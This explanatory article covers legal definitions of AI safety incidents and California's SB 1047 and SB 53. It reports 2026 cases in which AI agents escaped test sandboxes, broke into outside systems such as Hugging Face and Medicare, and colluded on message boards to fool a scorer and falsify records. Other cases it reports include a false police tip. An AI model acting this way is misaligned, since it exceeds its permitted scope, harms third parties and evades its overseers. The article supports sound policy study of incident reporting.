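# AI safety incidents: what the term means in law and how regulators have tried to prevent them

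## What counts as an incident: basic terms

In general use, an AI safety incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or clearly raises the risk of it. Regulators need a more precise definition to determine which events someone must report, investigate or prevent. A chatbot that gets a date wrong and a model that breaks out of a laboratory's test computers have both failed, but few people would want the government to investigate the chatbot's mistake.

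There is no single legal definition of an AI safety incident. The phrase "artificial intelligence safety incident" comes from one bill, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers have since used other terms and defined them differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Later that year The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, convened 36 experts from 12 countries in London for a closed-door discussion of serious incidents. The resulting report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, describes a "moving boundary": a narrow definition misses early warnings, while a broad one produces so many reports that the important ones get lost.

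### Models, agents and compute

A model is the program at the core of an AI system. Its weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A frontier model is a very capable general-purpose model, and the company or person that trains one is a frontier developer.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as a browser or a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds in its glossary that agents work with little or no human oversight. A chatbot's bad advice usually does damage only when a person acts on it, but an agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting files. Developers therefore test agents in a separate environment, often a "sandbox" with limited access to the internet and other computers. Things can go wrong during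 these tests, before any customer has used the model.

"Very capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have looked for something they can count. California's *SB 53* (2025), enacted a year after the veto, uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. Some duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

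Compute is a rough proxy for danger. Its main advantage is that a company can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. Its weakness is that developers learn to get better results from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. California's legislature seems to have expected this. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The legislature also acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

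### The OECD's definitions

The nearest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out after the OECD had reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

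- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition is broad. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organization's reputation. "Use" includes deliberate misuse. Because the definition also covers development, an incident can happen before a system is released. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

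A serious AI incident is an AI incident that causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda matched this wording to the European Union's draft AI Act, and they accept that jurisdictions may judge seriousness differently. They also accept that a series of small incidents may add up to a serious one.

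An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. In this scheme, hazards include near-misses, which are events that came foreseeably close to becoming incidents. (US federal guidance has since defined "near-miss" separately, tying it to loss of control over AI agents.) The definition of a hazard sets no numerical threshold for "plausibly". Almost any AI system in a hospital or a power station could plausibly hurt someone, so a legal duty to report every hazard would need a stricter test.

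A hypothetical case shows how the terms fit together. A hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses by body weight. After an update, the system reads weights recorded in pounds as kilograms and recommends about 2.2 times the correct dose. The faulty update is a hazard from the start. If a nurse notices an overdose before giving the drug, the event is a near-miss. If the nurse doesn't notice, and the patient becomes unwell and spends the night under observation, it is an AI incident. If the patient dies, it is a serious AI incident. The software makes the same mistake each time, so the classification depends on whether the nurse notices and how well the patient tolerates the overdose.

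Wei and Heim divide the sequence at different points. They define a hazard as a condition of the system, which becomes a "situation" once the system meets the outside world. An incident is any event that caused harm (a "harm event") or could have (a near-miss). The two sets of terms compare as follows when applied to the hospital.

| What happens | Perset and Aranda | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|
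| The faulty update exists but no ward has installed it | AI hazard | Hazard |
| The update goes live on a ward | AI hazard | Situation |
| A nurse catches the overdose | AI hazard (near-miss) | Incident (near-miss) |
| A patient takes the overdose and recovers | AI incident | Incident (harm event) |
| A patient takes the overdose and dies | Serious AI incident | Incident (harm event) |

The hospital with one caught overdose and one sick patient has therefore had either one incident or two, depending on which paper's definition it uses. Public counts also depend on the definition used. The Future Society notes that the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, accepts alleged harms and near-harms, including unverified claims. The OECD keeps its own count by applying its definitions to news coverage. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards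 Monitor*, the underlying service processes over 150,000 articles a day, but an overdose that a nurse quietly corrects is unlikely to appear in any of them.

The OECD's terms are not legally binding. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds a standard set of reporting criteria on these definitions. It presents the criteria as a complement to national reporting rules, which stay in force.

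### AI as the target or the source

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed sorting AI incidents by whether someone compromised the AI system. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) call the first category "AI under attack". This covers compromises of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as stealing the model, corrupting its training data, or planting instructions in text that the model will read (a "prompt injection"). The second category is misuse or malfunction, where the use or failure of the AI causes harm without any such compromise. Examples are a model that helps a criminal make a bioweapon and one that encourages a user's delusions.

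The split is practical, because different people have to respond to each kind of incident. Companies already have security teams and decades of guidance for break-ins, and NIST plans to update that guidance for attacks on AI. It plans separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focused particularly on national security and public safety.

An AI system can be both the target and the source of an incident, as when a hacker tampers with the hospital's dosing system and patients receive overdoses. Raunak and Cihon's wording would put this case under attacks, because their misuse and malfunction category excludes harm from a security compromise. An AI system can also be the attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, points out that an agent acting without instructions could break into another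 organization's computers. For the victim, that is a cybersecurity incident with an AI as its source. If the same agent instead made unauthorized payments, a security team watching for intruders might see nothing unusual. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds another role, the AI as deceiver, which might write an attacker's phishing emails or run a defender's decoy.

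The events reportable under California's SB 53 include unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, where the AI is the target, and loss of control of a frontier model, where the AI is the source of the harm. Either event must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Harm-based and risk-based definitions

That condition is a trigger, the part of a legal definition that makes an event reportable. A harm-based definition applies only once listed damage has occurred. A risk-based definition applies when an event raises the risk of serious damage, even if none has occurred. The OECD's "AI incident" is harm-based and its "AI hazard" is risk-based. The Future Society calls the two types of definition "damage-centered" and "concern-centered".

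Risk here means how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a plain-language companion to its definitions, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. An event can therefore raise risk greatly even if disaster remains unlikely.

Harm-based triggers are easier to apply than risk-based ones. A hospital generally knows whether a patient has died, and an inspector can still find out a year later. But if a nurse catches the mistake before it harms the patient, the regulator learns nothing, even though the fault is the same and there is still time to fix it. A risk-based trigger would cover that near miss, but somebody has to judge how close it came to causing harm. That will usually be the company whose product failed, which has a strong incentive to understate the danger.

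Changing a few words can turn a risk-based definition into a harm-based one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The enacted law still has one risk-based category, which covers a model that deceives its developer in particular circumstances.

Whether a definition is based on harm or on risk, a legislature must separately decide how much is required. It could write a risk-based definition that applies only when thousands of lives are in danger, or a harm-based one that a single bruise would satisfy. It also has to decide which causes count. The experts in London disagreed about whether "incident" should include the deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, such as a deepfake used for fraud. They also disagreed about slow, diffuse effects. Some regarded rapid job losses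 from automation as a reportable harm to society, while others saw AI systems functioning normally. The OECD definition clearly includes misuse. It is less clear whether it includes mass unemployment, which might count as harm to communities but has no obvious moment at which anyone would file a report.

### Acting before or after something goes wrong

Incident-based regulation consists of rules that impose duties or grant powers when an incident occurs. A company may have to report the event, investigate it or correct the cause. NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describe reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. They distinguish it from information sharing, the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

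An advance requirement is a duty that applies before anything has gone wrong, such as a rule that the hospital must test its dosing software on weights in both pounds and kilograms before installing it. A rule that the hospital must notify a regulator after an overdose would be incident-based, and so would a rule about near-misses, since by then the software has already failed. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 describes several advance requirements for AI developers and their suppliers, including third-party audits from 2028 and a requirement that operators of large computing clusters be able to shut down resources a customer is using to train an advanced model.

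A single law can cover both prevention and incident reporting. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. It also requires all frontier developers to report certain incidents. The two parts overlap because the framework must explain how the company will identify and respond to incidents.

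Wei and Heim give several reasons why checks before release may not be enough. One is normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. Another is that some of a model's abilities may be discovered only after release, when people use it in settings its developer never tested. These are good reasons to have incident rules, but they do not show that a government can do without advance requirements. At the London meeting, supporters of a reactive approach called advance requirements burdensome, speculative and politically hard to sustain. Supporters of precaution answered that some harms are irreversible and can spread quickly, so a government that waits for an incident may be too late to contain it.

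## The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their AI models had gained access to other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to, mostly while the companies were training or testing the models. These are the events governments now have in mind when they argue about what a company should have to report. They aren't a representative sample of what goes wrong with AI, since they leave out scams, deepfakes and bad medical advice.

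### The intrusion into Hugging Face

During a test in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in a technical report on August 26.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was using it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and on a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox with no route to the open internet, but on July 8 some got out. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's live systems, collected passwords and keys, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account at a storage company that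 OpenAI doesn't name, and took over an application that another customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify the system's owner. The company had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data.

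OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19 for a different reason. Agents had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On July 20, they told Hugging Face that the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. Fortune (2026) noted that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

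It had missed several earlier warnings, which OpenAI's report lists in some detail:

- On May 8 an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried, and failed, to break through to the internet.
- On May 12 and 13 agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. One asked for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board.
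- On May 26 agents reached the internet and created a repository on Hugging Face using other people's credentials. At around the same time an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out the software store. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about.

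Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Each of these events would count as at least an AI hazard under the OECD's definitions. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant.

Part of the difficulty was classifying the incident. According to OpenAI's report, agents' behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident, so spotting it may take several specialist teams. The company is writing rules on which behavior staff must escalate, based on severity, and who may halt the work. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model involved.

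### Why the agents did it

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings from over a thousand transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

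In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of text that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of which it had made impossible by mistake. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and they came across each other while looking. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

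The agents quickly worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they put most of their effort into fooling the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face to look for other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Stealing the answers was a lesser motive, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate answer.

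The agents coordinated much of this. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agreed to wreck their own runs to gather information for the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack soon joined in. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They went ahead because they expected the results to be widely useful to the other agents and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

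In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also ran small, successful tests of falsifying the records of what they had done. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter summary under the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and almost always targeted the scorer. It attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the unreleased model accounted for nearly all of it.

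The investigation is good evidence about why the agents acted as they did, but OpenAI is still the main source on what it knew and when. The researchers took no payment, and they report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But they had only six days on site, and OpenAI supplied the data and could redact any non-public information. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's response.

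### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The most detailed timeline is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

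Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything.

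OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. It didn't email Services Australia until September 10, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the message until the following afternoon, and staff confirmed the security flaw on September 15. The Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay, since the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

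Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Albanese described the case in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). Three other Australian government systems may also have been affected.

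OpenAI apologized and, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation. Incident reporting often involves this tradeoff, because an early report will contain mistakes and a complete one arrives too late to help the victim much. In this case, though, the first email was short, and little in it seems to have needed a month to prepare.

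### RubyGems and the wiki

People outside OpenAI exposed the next two cases. RubyGems is a public library of software packages written in the programming language Ruby. On May 12, Maciej Mensfeld, a member of its security team, reported a major attack involving hundreds of malicious packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new users while it dealt with the attack.

Four months later three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, argued that OpenAI's agents had been responsible. The software developer Willison (2026) summarizes their case in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many of the packages had "oai" in the name, author field or email address, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The packages also collected files similar to those gathered in another episode by agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. Willison finds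 this similarity the most convincing point. The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits together well. OpenAI was still looking into the report on September 15, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

Nobody outside the company knows exactly what the agents had been asked to do. Many of the packages collected public documents from British government websites, including material about the London borough of Southwark, which suggests a research task. Collecting them did little harm to the councils, but it did harm RubyGems. The agents also tried to steal API keys, the credentials that programs use to identify themselves, but it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

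The researchers reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs or found it and didn't disclose it. By August 12, the company had already found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs.

The episode OpenAI had confirmed was the "wiki incident", in which its agents used DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, as another message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on September 4.

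OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. It accepted that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It also promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks before acknowledging the episode. A few days after the acknowledgment, researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

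The agents did very little damage by filling up an abandoned wiki, so a harm-based definition of an incident would probably exclude it. The episode is still useful evidence, because the agents were doing on someone else's website what they also did inside OpenAI's network.

OpenAI disclosed six more cases in September, as the public debate over AI safety grew more heated (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

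### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made its first disclosure soon after OpenAI's. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reported that a review had found three instances of Claude gaining unauthorized access to different companies. Anthropic's defense, as PBS reported, was that safety testing comes before a model's release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. That is a good reason to test, but it does less to justify involving three companies that had not agreed to take part.

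Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on August 10 and weren't satisfied with the reply. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter asking again whether anyone at Anthropic, or at its outside testing firm Irregular, had noticed odd activity in the test environments before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The letter mentions that one of the incidents, in June, involved an internal research model, and welcomes Anthropic's commitment to an independent review with METR.

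On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a second group of cases, stranger and mostly milder than the first. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications. One dates from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department hadn't processed any of them when they came to light, and it said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

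In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 the model was working through an automated exercise in which it had to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips. The model used the form to tell the police that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page didn't contain a description.

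According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes from Anthropic's report, the model was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out sending a form. It is therefore debatable how far the model went beyond them, since it had been told to perform tasks on webpages and did so, although any sensible person would have stopped at this page.

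The tip went to spam, and no detective followed up on it. Hoefer said Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. The department criticized the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic's October report also describes models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

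### Google's Gemini

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

When an outside lab tests a model, it is less clear who should notice a break-in and tell the victim. A developer that runs its own tests should do both, but if another firm runs them, that firm may have the network logs while the developer has the model and the legal duties. Irregular's role in Anthropic's evaluations raises the same problem. A reporting rule needs to specify who must report, because otherwise each firm may reasonably assume that the other will.

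### The cases compared

The table omits the six further cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. Where the date the victim learned of the incident is unknown, the last column gives the date or delay of public disclosure.

| Date (2026) | Actor | Affected party | Harm | Delay before notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 (first reported) | Agents that researchers attribute to OpenAI | RubyGems | New sign-ups suspended; attempted theft of keys | About four months, and then from outside researchers |
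| Before September | OpenAI agents | DSEwiki | Roughly 17,000 unwanted posts | Outside researchers made it public on September 4 |
| June 19 | OpenAI agent | Services Australia | Non-public files read; no sign of access to personal data | 83 days |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents | Hugging Face, plus customers of two other services | Private code, credentials and some internal data taken | 9 days |
| One in June; others by late July | Claude models | Three companies | Unauthorized access | Public by August 10 |
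| May and August | Claude model | US State Department | 20 incomplete visa applications, none processed | Public on October 9 |
| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Philadelphia police | One false tip, caught as spam | About 11 weeks |
| Before December | Gemini | Three companies | Unauthorized access | Nearly two months before the public knew |

Nobody is known to have been killed or physically hurt in these cases. The losses were mostly private data, staff time and trust. The police tip came closest to affecting someone's safety, since it could have led detectives to pursue an innocent person, but detectives never received it.

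No one told the systems to target these particular victims. OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents to hack only their assigned targets, and the other tasks were ordinary ones such as research and form-filling. Most of the events happened during the developer's own training or testing, before any customer was involved. A law whose duties begin when a company releases a model could therefore miss nearly all of them, even though the people affected were outsiders who didn't know a test was under way.

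Each delay had two parts, the time the company took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell anyone. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack and told Hugging Face the same day. It had recorded the Medicare breach within 54 days, then waited another 29 days to tell anyone. Anthropic took about ten weeks to spot the police tip but told the department fairly soon afterwards. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would shorten only the second part. Shortening the first part requires developers to monitor their agents closely enough to know what the agents are doing.

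The number of cases in the table is not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Several cases surfaced only because a developer reviewed its old logs or because volunteers searched the edit history of a defunct wiki. OpenAI has the most cases, but it also reviewed billions of runs and let outsiders read its transcripts. A company with no cases in the table may have safer models, or it may not have looked for incidents.

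## California's SB 1047 and the "artificial intelligence safety incident"

SB 1047 would have required the developers of very expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, and to tell the state within 72 hours about anything that made one more likely. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident" is still worth studying because it was based on risk, whereas SB 53 mostly requires actual harm before a company has to report.

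### Four routes to an incident

In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an "artificial intelligence safety incident" is one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring by means of" four things:

- Autonomous behavior. A model does something "other than at the request of a user". For example, an agent that handles a power company's billing starts probing the controls of the grid.
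- Loss of the weights. This covers theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access and escape. A hacker might copy the weights, an employee might post them online by mistake, or a model might copy itself to an outside server.
- Critical failure of technical or administrative controls. For example, a faulty update switches off the filter that stops a model from explaining how to make nerve gas.
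- Unauthorized use to cause or "materially enable" critical harm. For example, a criminal group uses a stolen account to plan an attack on a city's water supply.

The definition's grammar is ambiguous. If "by means of" goes with "increases", one of these four things must already have happened. If it goes with "occurring", the incident only has to make a disaster by one of these routes more likely. For example, if a hacker has stolen the passwords that protect a model's weights but hasn't yet used them, that is an incident on the second reading but perhaps not on the first. The first reading is probably intended, since earlier drafts simply listed the four events as incidents.

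### Critical harm and covered models

The bill reserves "critical harm" for disasters that a covered model causes or materially enables:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
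- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition doesn't say how many casualties count as "mass casualties". Because the third item refers to criminal law, it excludes honest mistakes, however costly. A trading agent that lost $600 million on a bad forecast wouldn't have caused a critical harm, but one that took the same sum by forging payment orders might have.

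The bill also excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the words "ordinary person" limit this exclusion. If a model pieced together obscure virology papers in a way that only an expert could, and someone used the result to release a bioweapon, that would still be a critical harm. Two further exclusions cover harm to which the model did not materially contribute and harm unconnected with the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

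Early drafts had a broader exclusion, for any harm that wouldn't be significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the law might not cover because the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

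A "covered model" is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, using computing power that would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer estimates this cost, and the estimate must be reasonable. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counts if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs over $10 million. The incident rules extend to certain copies of a covered model, including copies combined with other software, so a model is still subject to the bill when it is put inside an agent.

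In June 2024 the committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the required computing power. The bill was therefore aimed at models that, as far as the committee knew, nobody had built yet.

### How much extra risk counts

"Demonstrably" requires evidence that the risk increased but sets no minimum size for the increase. If someone could prove that a theft of model weights raised the yearly chance of a critical harm from one in a million to two in a million, the bill, read literally, would require a report. It would not require one for a far larger increase that nobody could prove.

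It would be difficult to prove that an incident had made a critical harm more likely, because there is no record of past AI disasters from which to calculate the odds. In a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, objected that developers did not yet have the standardized evaluations to confirm with confidence that a system could cause such a harm. Without these evaluations, it is even harder to show that an incident has increased the risk.

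A developer could still infer from what it knows that the risk has increased. If its tests show that a model can break into industrial control systems, and a criminal gang then steals the model, the risk has clearly gone up, even though nobody can quantify the increase. A court might well accept this as a demonstration, but the bill doesn't say whether it should.

Some incidents reveal a danger without adding to it. If an agent escapes from a sandbox through an old flaw, the escape may even reduce the risk if the company then repairs the flaw. But while the agent is loose, it can do things it couldn't do before. A company wanting to avoid a report would stress that the flaw already existed, and a regulator would stress what the agent could do after escaping. The bill would have been clearer if it had also covered incidents that reveal a serious risk.

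The developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk had increased, since usually only the developer would have known about the incident. If the state later sued over a missing report, the attorney general would normally have had to prove the case with much less information than the developer had. The attorney general would have had two other sources, though. The bill barred developers from preventing employees from reporting violations or unreasonable risks of critical harm. From 2026, it also required each developer to have a yearly independent audit, with a report listing any breaches the auditor found, including failures to report an incident.

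### The duty to report

Section 22603(g) requires the developer to report each incident affecting a covered model, or a covered copy that it controls, to California's attorney general within 72 hours. The developer is whoever carried out the model's initial training or a large enough fine-tuning. The 72 hours start when the developer learns of the incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to end.

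The reporting duty doesn't depend on whether the developer has released the model, so it could apply to internal tests. Only the developer has to report, even when another firm does the testing. But the 72-hour deadline depends on what the developer knows, so it might never start if the testing firm noticed a break-in and didn't tell the developer.

The section doesn't list what a report must contain. A comparison of two late versions of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows that a state agency could have issued guidance with more specific requirements, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The reporting clause doesn't require the developer to tell the victim or the public.

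The bill's penalties covered far fewer cases than its reporting duty. The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a developer's first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. But these penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This was a serious weakness in a rule meant to catch early warnings, because a developer that failed to report a near-miss might have broken the law without owing a penalty, although the attorney general could still have asked a court for an order.

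### How the drafts changed

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no general test of risk for incidents. Any theft of a covered model's weights counted as one. Autonomous behavior counted if it was a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but the draft didn't define "unsafe". Reports would go to a new Frontier Model Division, which would publish them in anonymized form.

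| Version (2024) | What counted as an incident | Who received reports |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Any of the four events, with autonomous behavior limited to sustained, unsafe behavior | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology |
| April 16 | Autonomous behavior had to "materially" increase the risk of a hazardous capability being used; some models became exempt from the rules on weights and controls | The same division |
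| June, as the committee proposed | Any of the four, if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm | Frontier Model Division, moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| August, final | Nearly the same as in June | Attorney general |

The April version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) tested the size of the increase in risk, but only for autonomous behavior. In June the committee replaced this with a test of proof and applied it to all four routes. It described the wider rewrite as a simplification, because the bill had been switching between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms". The effect on incidents was larger than that suggests. The theft of a non-exempt model no longer counted automatically, while autonomous behavior now had to increase the risk demonstrably instead of materially. (An earlier amendment had already dropped the requirement that the behavior be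 sustained and unsafe.)

Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division in August. Calvin attributes this to worries about "excessive institutional overhead", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists it among the changes Anthropic had requested. The division's main remaining tasks went to the Government Operations Agency, but publishing incident reports wasn't one of them, so other developers would have had less chance to learn from an incident. Companies may also have been more guarded with the attorney general, who could sue them, than with a technical office.

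### Three cases from 2026

The bill never became law, so the analysis below is of how its definition might have applied. It assumes that each model was large and expensive enough to be covered.

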